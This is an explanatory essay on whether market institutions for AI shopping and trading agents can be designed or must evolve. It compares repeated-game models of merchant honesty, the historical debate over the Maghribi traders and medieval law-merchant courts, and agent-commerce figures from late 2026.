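# Can institutions for AI agents be designed quickly, or must they evolve?

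## The problem that trading institutions solve, and the agent economy

Trading institutions are the rules that make traders' promises believable, together with the expectations and sanctions that lead people to follow them. Examples include courts, credit records, registered names, escrow accounts and card-payment guarantees. Some evolved among merchants over generations, while governments and companies designed others in advance. How quickly these institutions can develop has become a practical question since 2025, when software companies began to release AI agents. These are programs built on large language models that can carry out tasks with many steps, including making payments, without a person directing each step. The agent economy is trade in which these agents search, negotiate, buy or sell with little human involvement in each deal. It is still tiny, but economists and computer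 scientists already disagree about whether its institutions can be designed or must evolve.

### One deal, and why each side may cheat

Merchants at the fairs of Champagne, which were central to European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, often brought only samples. The seller promised to deliver goods of the same quality at a later time and place, and the buyer promised to pay in a certain form. If the buyer paid in spring for cloth due in autumn, the seller would earn more by sending poorer cloth, or none, than by keeping the promise. If the cloth came first, the buyer would have a good reason not to pay.

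Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model such a deal as a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if both were honest than if both cheated. In their model, each trader earns a profit of 1 if both are honest. If only one cheats, the cheater gets α and the honest trader gets −β. If both cheat, there is no real trade and each gets 0.

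| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Trader is honest** | 1 for each | trader −β, partner α |
| **Trader cheats** | trader α, partner −β | 0 for each |

The game assumes that α is above 1, so a player gains by cheating an honest partner. It also assumes that α − β is below 2, so cheating reduces the two players' combined payoff. Compared with an honest deal, the cheat gains α − 1 and the victim loses 1 + β, which is more. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, the cheat gains 1 and the victim loses 2.5.

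If the two meet only once, each does better by cheating, whether the other is honest (α > 1) or cheats (0 > −β). So both cheat and gain nothing. The model has the traders choose at the same moment. In the cloth deal they take turns, but they still gain nothing, because a buyer who has to pay first can foresee that the seller will cheat and so doesn't trade.

The size of β matters even where many traders are honest. A trader who gets 0 by walking away will risk an honest deal with a stranger only if the chance that the stranger is honest is at least β/(1 + β), which is 60 percent when β = 1.5. If the chance is lower, even honest traders stay out of the market.

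### What changes when traders meet again

The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a trader values the next deal relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes from the next deal, and 0.81 if it comes from the deal after that. An endless run of honest deals, starting now and each earning a profit of 1, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

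Now suppose a cheated partner never deals honestly with the cheat again. Cheating then brings α once and 0 ever after, so the trader gives up all future gains from the relationship. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ α, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/α. The trader needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 when α = 2, and at least 0.9 when α = 10, as with one unusually large order.

Punishment doesn't have to last for ever. Milgrom and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's result that "tit for tat" (be honest at first, then copy whatever the partner did last time) also keeps both sides honest if δ is close enough to 1. They take δ to be near 1 when people trade often and near 0 when they will probably never meet again. North, one of the three, writes in his essay *Institutions* that cooperation is usually worthwhile when play is repeated, players have complete information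 about each other's past conduct and there are few of them. Cooperation is hard to sustain without these conditions or when the game has a known end.

Large markets fail on most of those counts. Institutions can help, and each can be read as a change to one of the variables. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until someone confirms the goods, cuts α because a seller who ships nothing collects nothing. A refund guarantee cuts β, which makes it less risky to try a stranger. A shared record of conduct increases the future losses from cheating, because the cheat loses business with other people as well. This has much the same effect as the same two traders meeting more often.

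### Designed, evolved and in between

The economic historian Avner Greif distinguishes contract-enforcement institutions that arise unintentionally as people pursue their private interests from those that people create deliberately. An evolved institution, in this sense, formed through many separate choices without anyone planning the whole. A designed institution has main rules that an identifiable body wrote before putting them into use.

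Design and evolution are the ends of a scale, and most real institutions fall somewhere between them. Merchants worked out the commercial law of the medieval fairs over a long period. Yet in Milgrom and colleagues' account, the local lord or his agents could appoint the judges at the Champagne fairs, register transactions and tax them, so a fair amount was arranged deliberately. This scale is separate from the distinction between private and public enforcement, because a company can design an institution without the state's help and a state's courts can evolve case by case.

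The fairest way to compare the speed of the two kinds of institution is to count from the first known attempt to reliable routine use. An institution reaches that point when ordinary traders routinely rely on it and it does what it promises. Counting from the launch of the version that finally worked would leave out the failed attempts and make nearly every institution look fast.

Shopping by AI agents shows the difference the rule makes. In early December 2026 Ernie Tedeschi, head of economic research at the payments company Stripe, called it "a three-month-old technology" in remarks to the *New York Times*, relayed by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That count starts in September 2026, when Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can buy things for its user. But Stripe had announced a wallet for agents that spring, and in September 2025 it had launched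 Instant Checkout with OpenAI, a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT. Instant Checkout was later rolled back because too few consumers used it, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions*. By the rule, the count starts no later than September 2025 and is still running at least fifteen months later, because very few people yet pay this way routinely.

### Agent commerce in late 2026

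Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. Landymore compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same shopping days a year earlier, which works out to one dollar in 2,000. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts the agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. Manic counts orders more widely rather than dollars at one company, but both shares are less than a tenth of one percent.

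Reported growth rates for agent purchases vary widely. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) gives Stripe's own figures: agent spending reached 115 times its level of September 1, a pace of more than $1 billion a year. That implies a starting level of only about $24,000 a day. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which gives live figures from the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, puts agent orders at 197 times the previous year's peak season but only 16 times their level in early September. These multiples depend mostly on each company's starting point, so they are a poor guide to the size of the market. Agent spending through Stripe also nearly doubled from the previous Friday to Black Friday, with 71 percent more transactions and 49 percent more users. This is better evidence that the growth is real, although ordinary shopping also jumps that week.

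Agents mostly buy what people buy online. In the first half of November, flights, other travel and lodging made up more than 40 percent of agent spending through Stripe. On Black Friday, retail goods made up 63 percent. The average agent order on Forter's network this season was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Over the preceding three months, travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119, and about a quarter of all agent orders were under $50.

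A few large companies run the agents that do this buying. In the last full week of November, Meta's Muse placed 53 percent of agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19 percent and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18 percent. ChatGPT and Google's agent use commerce protocols, which engineers designed for agents. Under these published rules, a shop hands its checkout to the agent. Muse and Grok use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, adding items to the cart and filling in the forms. Ordinary pages carried 15 percent of agent orders on the network in the week of September 7 and 80 percent in the week of November 23, after Muse arrived.

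Sellers use agents more for the work around a deal than for making the deal. 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes Zhang Qianchao, who exports custom baseball caps as a one-person company with more than 80 agents. The agents search foreign social media for trends, sketch new caps and answer enquiries from abroad. Zhang uses Accio, an Alibaba platform. Alibaba says more than 10 million small and medium-sized firms do business on it. Wang Qiang, a vice-president of Alibaba's wholesale site 1688, expects the logic of commerce to change once buyers and sellers both have agents, because sellers will then need standardised specifications, traceable quality and credible performance that a machine can read. The need for credible performance arises from the cheating problem discussed earlier.

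For now, people keep close control over what their agents spend. When Muse pays through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, the user approves the total of every purchase in the chat. Stripe says that more than a million businesses accept Link directly. For the others, it issues a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase, and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. Many shoppers would want at least this much control. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions for them. Retailers are wary too. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) found them split over how much access to give agents, and Amazon blocks agents from outside the company.

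Today's agent commerce is therefore a weak test of agent institutions. The buying agent acts for a person with a payment card, a registered business runs the shop, and existing remedies still apply if the parcel never arrives. An agent that made its own deal with another agent, with no person approving the total, would need more than these protections.

### Where the default path leads, and what is missing

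*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies possible agent economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy may be intentional, meaning built for a purpose such as safe experimentation, or emergent, meaning it arises as many people adopt the technology. Its permeability is the degree to which it and the human economy can affect each other. A sealed test market would be intentional and impermeable. If an agent economy is emergent and fully permeable, agents take part in the existing human economy.

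The paper forecast that, without deliberate change, things would drift to that opposite corner, and the shopping figures of late 2026 seem to fit the forecast closely. It warns that failures in an open agent economy could spread to everyone else's economy. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Closing the border between the two economies is hard because its permeability depends on many actors together, and no single one controls it. Amazon can block agents from its own shop, but an agent can take its order to another.

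Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, approach the problem through law and economics. They point out that markets rest on property, contract and agency law, on courts and on private record-keeping, all of which people built for people. Among the things they say agents lack are a system of identity and registration that reliably shows whose agent is whose, and rules for liability. One option is to hold a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, but few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control. Another is to let agents sue and be sued in their own name, which would require them to own assets that a court could seize.

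Records of conduct raise hard design questions, such as whether an agent's accidental breach of contract should stay on its record permanently. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which erasing old records sometimes improves results, and other work in which cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down if they can tamper with their records. They also suggest that agents may need licences to work in fields such as law or finance, as people do for some occupations. And they question the legal boundary of the firm, because a regulator can test a finished car without entering the factory, but judging an advanced AI model takes access to training data and methods that companies keep secret.

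The list dates from September 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. For example, Forter now advises shops to recognise agents that sign their requests, using schemes from Visa and the internet company Cloudflare. A signature can identify the agent making a request, but it doesn't settle who pays when the agent breaks a promise.

### Grow, build, or build on what has grown

The argument that such institutions must evolve rests mainly on the history of medieval merchants. Benson (2010) argues that long-distance trade could expand only as merchants found ways to make commitments credible across distance and culture, and that the basic concepts of international commercial law formed in the same period as the trade that needed them. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, stress that authorities did not enforce private commercial contracts, so international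 merchants set up their own courts and served as the judges. On this view, it was the traders who knew which rules would work. Friedrich Hayek makes the same point more generally in his argument about scattered knowledge. Neither work on merchants concerns AI, and evidence that an institution evolved does not show that it had to evolve.

The history is also in dispute. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in a survey of research on economic growth, reject the common belief that private arrangements successfully replaced missing public authorities, and they count the Champagne fairs among the counterexamples. If they are right, the merchants had more help from rulers than the story suggests. This weakens the claim that trade can do without the state more than the claim that institutions evolve, since public courts may also have developed piecemeal.

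Tomašev and colleagues argue that institutions for agents can and should be built in advance, mainly because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often can't supervise them in real time. Hadfield and Koh lean the same way, calling the eventual shape of the agent economy "a design choice", though they raise more design questions in their chapter than they answer. Speed is a good reason to want designed institutions, but that doesn't mean they would work, and a fast market also gives cheats more chances to find loopholes in new rules.

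An intermediate view is that design works, but only when it builds on norms and practices that have already evolved. North took this view in his 1993 Nobel lecture, saying that economies that adopt another country's formal rules get different results because their informal norms and enforcement differ. Peter Boettke, Christopher Coyne and Leeson argued in 2008 that new institutions stick to the extent that they fit existing local practice, so Leeson does not reject all design. The model of Milgrom and colleagues suggests a mechanism. Its judges cannot seize anyone's goods, and their rulings have force only because they supply information to a reputation system that traders already care about.

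So far the shopping figures fit North's view best. Link's wallet for agents spread within months by issuing card numbers that shops already accepted, while the purpose-built protocols, which work only where a shop has adopted them, lost most of their share of orders. This evidence covers one season at very low volume and relies partly on claims by companies with products to sell. The agents could also use arrangements people had already built for nearly everything they needed, and far fewer of these would be available in a market where agents dealt only with one another.

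## Reputation among medieval merchants

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are the best-known example of traders who supposedly managed with little help from the law. Their name comes from the Maghrib, the Muslim lands west of Egypt. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's work, the group emerged in the tenth century, when many Jewish traders left Baghdad as conditions there worsened. Almost everything historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Old Cairo. People put old papers there that might contain the name of God, and thousands of ordinary business papers ended up with them.

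### Goods in someone else's hands

A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell flax in Palermo could sail with it or ask someone in Palermo to sell it for him. Using an agent let him trade in several ports at once, but the agent then held goods he didn't own, and the merchant couldn't see what happened to them. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, notes that the agent could run off with the goods, report less money than he received, or neglect the work. From Fustat, the merchant couldn't tell whether a low price was due to the agent's misconduct or to bad luck.

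Most of these agents worked without pay. Under an arrangement called *suhba*, or "formal friendship", two merchants did each other services of equal value. Harvard Law School's *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)* (2017) gives the example of a merchant who repays an agent for selling his flax abroad by introducing the agent to other important merchants. The Maghribis didn't invent this arrangement. Jewish Review of Books' *Historical Agency* describes such exchanges as central to the economy of the medieval Islamic world. Greif notes that formal friendship gave a merchant the least legal protection of the arrangements available to the Maghribis.

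### Why uninvolved merchants would punish a cheat

Greif thinks that agents stayed honest because cheating one Maghribi trader meant losing business with the rest. Economists call this a multilateral reputation mechanism. In his original account, the traders formed what he calls a coalition, whose members hired only one another and never again employed an agent who had cheated any of them. If the cheat later sent out goods of his own, other agents could cheat him without harming their reputations. This threat was serious because 71 percent of the traders Greif counted both sent goods through agents and handled goods for others.

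According to Greif, merchants who lost nothing still have reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated someone else, because he has become more expensive to hire. An agent stays honest only if he expects to earn enough from future work to outweigh the temptation to steal. An agent with a good name could lose all his future work in the group, while one whom everybody already shuns has little left to lose, so keeping him honest takes higher pay. Each merchant therefore avoids cheats for his own profit, and nobody has to punish the merchants who hire them. This depends on what traders expect. If they think that only the victim will care, a cheat's prospects with everyone else are as good as before, and the other traders have no reason to avoid him. Either expectation sustains itself once traders share it.

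Milgrom and colleagues reach a similar result with the game from the previous section. Traders change partners after every deal, but each knows how the next partner behaved last time. The rule is to deal honestly, except that a trader in good standing cheats a partner who broke the rule in the previous deal. A trader who skips this duty has broken the rule as well, and the next partner punishes him for it. Their Theorem 1 states that nobody gains by departing from the rule if

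δ ≥ max[ β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β) ].

The second term is the lowest δ at which a merchant has no reason to cheat an honest partner. Cheating brings him an extra α − 1 now, but the punishment turns a profit of 1 into a loss of β in the next deal, which costs him δ(1 + β) in present value. The first term is the lowest δ at which a cheat will accept the punishment. He has to deal honestly with a partner who cheats him, which costs β, but he regains his good standing, which is worth δ(1 + β). With α = 2 and β = 1.5, the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.6.

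This δ applies to the next deal with anyone, which is why a group can sustain cooperation when a pair cannot. If a trader with δ = 0.9 meets a given partner only once in ten deals, the discount factor between the two is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is below the 0.5 needed when the only threat is losing one partner, but the trader's δ of 0.9 is well above the 0.6 that the group needs.

Cheating is harder to deter when news of it travels slowly. Suppose a trader can cheat three partners before the news gets out. At these payoffs he gains an extra 3, while one round of punishment reduces his payoff by at most 2.5, so the group would have to punish him for longer. Theorem 2 covers the extreme case, in which two endless lines of traders walk past each other, no pair meets twice, and nobody knows anything about a stranger's past. Every trader then cheats at every opportunity, however much he values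 the future. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to honesty is the cost of finding out and passing on what people did, not how rarely any two of them meet. They also cite work by Michihiro Kandori, who found that honesty can survive this ignorance under other ways of pairing traders, but that a minor disturbance makes it collapse.

### The case of Abūn ben Sadaqa

The direct evidence that the Maghribis behaved like this comes from a handful of letters. In 1055 Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to Hayyim ben Ammar, who had done business with him before. People were saying that Abūn had consumed the money of a Maghribi elder. He complained that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, that Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, no longer answered him, and that people brought up the accusation whatever they were discussing with him. Greif infers that word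 of an embezzlement spread and that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abūn.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, dispute nearly every part of this account. Abūn mentions something a person heard in "the court of the Head", and they take this to mean that his accusers had taken legal action. They place Hayyim in Alexandria, 315 miles from Jerusalem, rather than Sicily, more than 1,300 miles away. Greif also wrote that Abūn got his business back by paying compensation, but they found no mention of this in the letters he cited. They point out that Abūn was trading with Nahray again within four years.

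Greif replied twice. He says that *majlis*, the word translated as "court", can mean any hall where people gather, and that other letters show Hayyim living in Palermo. But in his first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he conceded that Abūn's opponents may have approached a Muslim court and that nobody knows whether the informant heard a rumour or a formal complaint.

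The source of the money seems more important than the distance to Sicily. In the 2012 reply, Greif follows the historian Moshe Gil in thinking the money was the estate of a Maghribi trader who had died in Jerusalem, and in a footnote he identifies the dead man as Hayyim's father. If that is right, Hayyim was an injured party with his own reasons to break with Abūn, and the quarrel was over an inheritance, not goods sent to an agent. The evidence of punishment by uninvolved people is then limited to Nahray, one other merchant who ignored Abūn's letters, and the general hostility Abūn describes.

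That is still more than a victim acting alone. In another letter Abūn wrote that "in these lands there is no one who will partner up" with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name of the charge but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. Because the accusation did lasting damage even though he cleared his name, the case is decent evidence that reputation mattered beyond the two parties but poor evidence that the right people suffered for it.

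### What the counts can and can't show

Edwards and Ogilvie examine all five cases in which Greif sees punishment by the group, and conclude that none shows a coalition acting. In their reading, news of a dispute reached one or two towns, and any sanctions came from people who already knew the parties. They doubt that news could have travelled fast enough for wider punishment. Two brothers in Algeria, for example, wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also called each other liars, and if an accused man had to pay compensation to win back his business, a false accusation could be profitable. (*Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) had reworked Greif's model to bring it closer to the traders' actual punishments.) Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that the Maghribis often used both Jewish and Muslim courts, so the law was their main way of enforcing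 contracts.

Greif answered the last point by counting court documents. Gil published 818 documents connected with these traders, mainly letters, and Greif finds only 26 court documents among them. Elsewhere in the same article he counts 29 in Gil's main collection of 745, a small discrepancy that hardly affects the argument. Of those 29, 12 concern trade and at most six concern disputes with agents. Another 13 deal with the estates of dead traders, for which going to court was compulsory. Each trader left only one estate but might have employed agents hundreds of times, so six disputes is a very low number. In a separate study of about 900 documents, Goldberg found that legal action of any kind took up little more than 1 percent of the text.

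Greif also says that about 75 percent of agency relations had no legal contract. This is a rough estimate, because it is based on length of text rather than a count of relationships. Of the passages about agency dealings that Goldberg could classify, 75 percent by length concerned formal friendships. Greif used length because counting the relationships was impractical, and he sees no reason why one kind should take up more space than the other. But formal friendships could well have taken up more, since merchants with no contract to refer to may have had more to explain in their letters.

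The counts are enough to refute the claim that courts were the main method, but they don't show that courts were unimportant. As Greif accepts, lawsuits would be rare if the courts were so good that nobody dared to cheat, and also if they were so bad that nobody bothered to sue. His own theory has the same problem. He argues that punishments should be rare in the record because the threat of them works, and Edwards and Ogilvie object that anyone could use this argument to defend an imaginary institution.

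Other evidence suggests that the courts were weak at controlling agents. In 1085 a trader in Alexandria took legal action against a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts for about ten years, but only after hearing that the partner was in Fustat. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. Edwards and Ogilvie's best counterargument is that papers for Muslim courts had to be in Arabic script, and people had less reason to put those in the Geniza. Greif replies that many Arabic-script papers survive there, and that Jews took most civil cases to Jewish courts in this period.

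A dispute from around 1040 shows how law and reputation could work together. A merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the money from a sale. When a power of attorney against Yahya reached Tunisia, people who owed money to his late father's estate stopped paying. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that a legal document started these refusals and a judge ended them. Greif stresses that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without result, and was now threatening to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". These points are compatible, because people learned from a legal document to distrust Yahya and then punished him themselves by withholding payment.

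The two sides now disagree less than their tone suggests. In the 2012 version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts. Greif says that courts handled matters such as debts, and that his main argument would hold even if the relevant group turned out to be Arab Jewish traders in general. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) takes a position between them. She argues that the business community did use its power as a group, but in a rather different way from the one Greif proposed. In a later book, she found no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so.

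Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, uses about 200 letters to describe a mechanism that doesn't need a coalition. In her account, traders within each port knew one another well, and a smaller number of contacts linked the ports. A merchant could learn about a distant agent through a few of these contacts, without the news having to reach everyone. This seems the most plausible account so far, because it fits letters in which bad news reaches only a town or two but still does harm. Bernstein shows how such a network could have supported trade, but nobody can tell from the letters how much theft it prevented.

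### Genoa, and the trouble with strangers

Greif contrasts the Maghribis with Genoese merchants, who he thinks relied on courts and on each employer's own threat to dismiss a dishonest agent.

| | Maghribi traders, eleventh century | Genoese traders, twelfth century |
|---|---|---|
| **Traders who were both merchants and agents** | 71 percent | 21 percent |
| **Use of outsiders** | about 2 percent of agents were Muslim | non-Genoese carried or sent at least 18 percent of the value that went abroad through agents, 1155–1164 |
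| **What a cheating agent risked, according to Greif** | business with the whole group | one employer's business, and a lawsuit |

The figures on outsiders aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of agents and the other a share of value, and a man from the next town counted as an outsider in Genoa. The sources differ too. The Maghribis left private letters, while much of what survives from Genoa is contracts in notaries' ledgers, which would make any city seem to rely heavily on the law. Edwards and Ogilvie add that medieval Italian merchant houses also preferred to deal with relatives, because they could put family pressure on them. The two groups probably did differ, but only in degree.

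Greif's critics also point to partnerships between Maghribis and Muslims as proof that the group wasn't closed. Greif checked their references and found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners in the same body of documents. His theory predicts that members would rarely use outsiders. An outsider doesn't expect other members to hire him, so he has less to lose by cheating. If members used outsiders often, membership would be worth less and the threat of losing it would be weaker.

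This system limited whom the Maghribis worked with. They thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable kind, but they formed no agency relations with the Italian Jewish traders of the time. Newcomers could join, but slowly. Some Maghribis in Egypt married into local Jewish trading families, and then moved more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families already traded. Marriage is a reliable way to learn whom to trust, but it is too slow for a fast-growing market. Genoa's courts could hear cases between people with no such ties, and Greif believes this helped Europe develop markets among strangers. He also says we can't tell from the records which system worked better at the time.

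### How long it took, and how it ended

Nobody knows when Maghribi traders first withheld business from someone for cheating another trader. The practice took between a few decades and a century to develop if we count from the tenth-century migration to the letters of the early eleventh century, when the traders were routinely using distant agents. It may have taken longer, since in the ninth century Maghribis were already settling business with their agents by sending accounts. Greif leaves open how the group evolved.

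The Maghribis' group membership and channels for news seem to have come with their migration, so neither had to be set up to catch cheats. People who had moved west kept in touch with one another, and anyone could identify a Maghribi by his name, birthplace and relatives. About 15 percent of the content of their letters concerns how other traders behaved.

Greif thinks the shared expectation of punishment was older still. He traces it to the Muslim teaching that believers should correct any wrong they see, and to the Jewish idea that all the people of Israel are responsible for one another. If so, the part that took longest to develop was in place long before the traders needed it, and a group that started without it would take longer than they did to build a similar institution. This is the weakest part of his account. Edwards and Ogilvie reject it, and Jews and Muslims everywhere held these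 beliefs, so the beliefs alone can't explain why this group punished cheats together.

The system lasted through the eleventh century and perhaps well into the twelfth. Fewer letters survive from after about 1160, partly because the richest merchants had moved to New Cairo, away from the synagogue with the storeroom. European fleets pushed Jewish and Muslim traders out of the western Mediterranean during the twelfth century. Early in the thirteenth, an association of Muslim merchants, the Kārimīs, obtained a legal monopoly over much of the trade. Greif also blames Italian naval power. Reputation had kept agents honest, but it couldn't protect the traders from warships or a monopoly. Neither side in the debate thinks that a wave of cheating brought the Maghribis down.

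### What AI agents have at the start

AI agents can learn about cheating quickly, because software can check a shared record in a fraction of a second, while a letter across the Mediterranean could take months. But agents can also trade much faster. In the example above, cheating three partners before the news got out was worthwhile despite a single punishment, and an agent could do that in seconds. Either the record has to be updated as fast as agents make deals, or the penalty has to be much larger than the gain from one bad deal.

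Membership is harder to establish for AI agents. When Abūn tried to win back his friends, he signed his letter with the name of his North African birthplace to remind them that he was one of them. An agent has no birthplace or relatives, and its operator can easily start a fresh copy under a new name. If other agents can't connect the copy with its past, they are in the situation of Theorem 2, where everyone cheats.

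Reputation might work better if it attached to the companies that run the agents. A few large companies run most of today's shopping agents, and they are much easier to keep track of than several hundred medieval merchants. Each also has a lot of future business to lose. But this would be a closed group again, and a small newcomer with an honest agent would face the same problem as the Italian Jewish traders.

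Developers could program agents to refuse anyone on a list of known cheats, which would be far quicker than waiting for a culture to form. But for the threat of exclusion to work as it does in Greif's theory, each company would have to expect its rivals to follow the list even when a cheat offered them a good deal. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. The Maghribis had common customs, respected elders and Jewish courts to help them agree, and a false or unproven charge could still ruin a trader. Without a trusted way to check accusations, a shared list would spread false accusations as quickly as true ones.

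## Courts and records for traders who seldom meet

A judge can hear each accusation, decide whether it is true and keep the list of cheats. Milgrom and colleagues model such a judge, whom they call the law merchant. (Historians also use "law merchant" for the commercial law that medieval merchants supposedly shared.) The judge has no police and can't seize anyone's goods. The traders are the strangers of Theorem 2, so without the judge they would all cheat.

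### How the judge works

Each deal goes through six steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge Q to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record. The judge reveals nothing else.
2. The two trade, with the same payoffs as before (1 each for an honest deal, α for a cheat and −β for the victim).
3. Either trader can appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
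4. The judge works out what happened. If one trader was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J because some value can disappear on the way, for example if his wealth is in land that is hard to sell.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheat doesn't pay.

Everyone with a clean record queries the judge. If both partners have queried and both are clean, they deal honestly. Otherwise they refuse to trade, which in the game means that both cheat and get 0. Victims appeal, and a cheat pays if this is the only judgment against him. According to Theorem 3, nobody gains by departing from this pattern if, and only if,

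(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left-hand side is the most a cheat will give up to stay in the market. If he pays the judgment, he earns 1 − Q in every later deal, which is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. If he refuses, nobody deals honestly with him again and he earns nothing. So he pays only if f(J) is no larger than that value.

The right-hand side is a minimum for two reasons. Cheating brings a trader α − 1 more than honesty does, so the judgment has to cost him at least that much. The victim also has to receive at least what the appeal costs him, so J can't be less than C. This appears in the formula as f(J) ≥ f(C), which is equivalent because f rises with the amount. If J is smaller than C, victims don't appeal, the judge never learns of the cheating, and the cheat goes on trading.

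A judgment can be too large as well as too small. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the Champagne fairs had to keep each award below what the merchant who owed it would lose by never coming back.

The victim's loss, β, isn't in the formula because it has already happened when he decides whether to appeal, and he compares only the award, J, with the cost of appealing, C. So the system can deter cheating without properly compensating victims. The system also solves a problem with a simple list of cheats, which is that checking a partner's record costs money and mostly protects other people. A trader who skips the query saves its cost, Q, but he can't appeal and his partner won't deal honestly with him.

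If the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays C or f(J). Those costs only have to be low enough to make the threat believable. Each trader still pays Q on every deal, and so earns 1 − Q.

The judge needs to give out very little information. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasts this with blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which can keep every transaction ever made. He calls a full history "overkill" for this purpose, since traders only need to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment. A full payment history may also not be enough, because it shows that money moved, but somebody still has to decide whether the goods were acceptable. Almendares points out that a central judge is useful when people disagree about what counts as cheating.

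### Why cheap records change so little

In the hardest of Milgrom and colleagues' three numerical examples, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest deal (Q = 0.33), an appeal costs three times that profit (C = 3), half of any payment is lost on the way, and cheating pays seven times as much as honesty (α = 7). They find that the system still works when traders value the next period's profit at 90% of this period's (δ = 0.9).

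Half of any payment is lost, so the cheat must give up f(J) = 2J for the victim to receive J. The gain from cheating is α − 1 = 6, and f(C) is also 6, so the judgment must cost the cheat at least 6. Future trade is worth 0.67 × 9 = 6.03 to him, so he slightly prefers to pay. The paper lists the judgment itself as 6, but by its own formula the cheat gives up 6 and the victim receives 3. The victim also spent 3 on the appeal, so he ends up no better off than if he had not appealed.

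Software can make queries almost free. Milgrom and colleagues don't calculate how much that would help, but it follows from their formula. In the hardest case, the lowest workable δ is 6/(7 − Q). The table starts from that case, and one more thing gets cheaper in each row.

| Costs and temptation | Lowest δ at which the system works |
|---|---|
| Q = 0.33, C = 3, α = 7 | 0.90 |
| Q = 0.01, C = 3, α = 7 | 0.86 |
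| Q = 0.01, C = 0.3, α = 7 | 0.86 |
| Q = 0.01, C = 0.3, α = 3 | 0.67 |

Making information 33 times cheaper lowers the required δ only from about 0.90 to 0.86, and even free queries wouldn't get it below 0.857. Cheap appeals don't lower it further, because the judgment must still cost 6 given the gain from cheating. Escrow lowers it much more by reducing what a cheat can gain in one deal.

Frequent trade helps even more. If a trader makes ten deals in the time he used to make one, δ rises from 0.9 to 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.99. With the original costs, the system could then withstand an α of about 64. AI agents can trade very often, so they benefit from this as long as each agent keeps the same name.

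Cheap appeals matter most for small orders. Suppose an honest order earns $5, cheating earns $10, a query costs 5 cents, and payments arrive in full. If an appeal costs $50, then C = 10 and δ must be at least 0.91. If it costs $5, the minimum is 0.50. Many of the orders that agents place are too small to justify an ordinary lawsuit.

### A judge who wants a bribe

So far the judge is honest and never makes a mistake. Milgrom and colleagues relax the assumption of honesty by letting the judge demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record and threaten to report an unpaid judgment if he refuses. They show that traders may refuse even if they can't warn anybody else about the threat. Refusing loses a trader one deal, but if he pays once, he expects the judge to demand a bribe every time, which makes his future in the market worthless. If everyone refuses, the judge loses a fee and gains nothing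 by making the threat.

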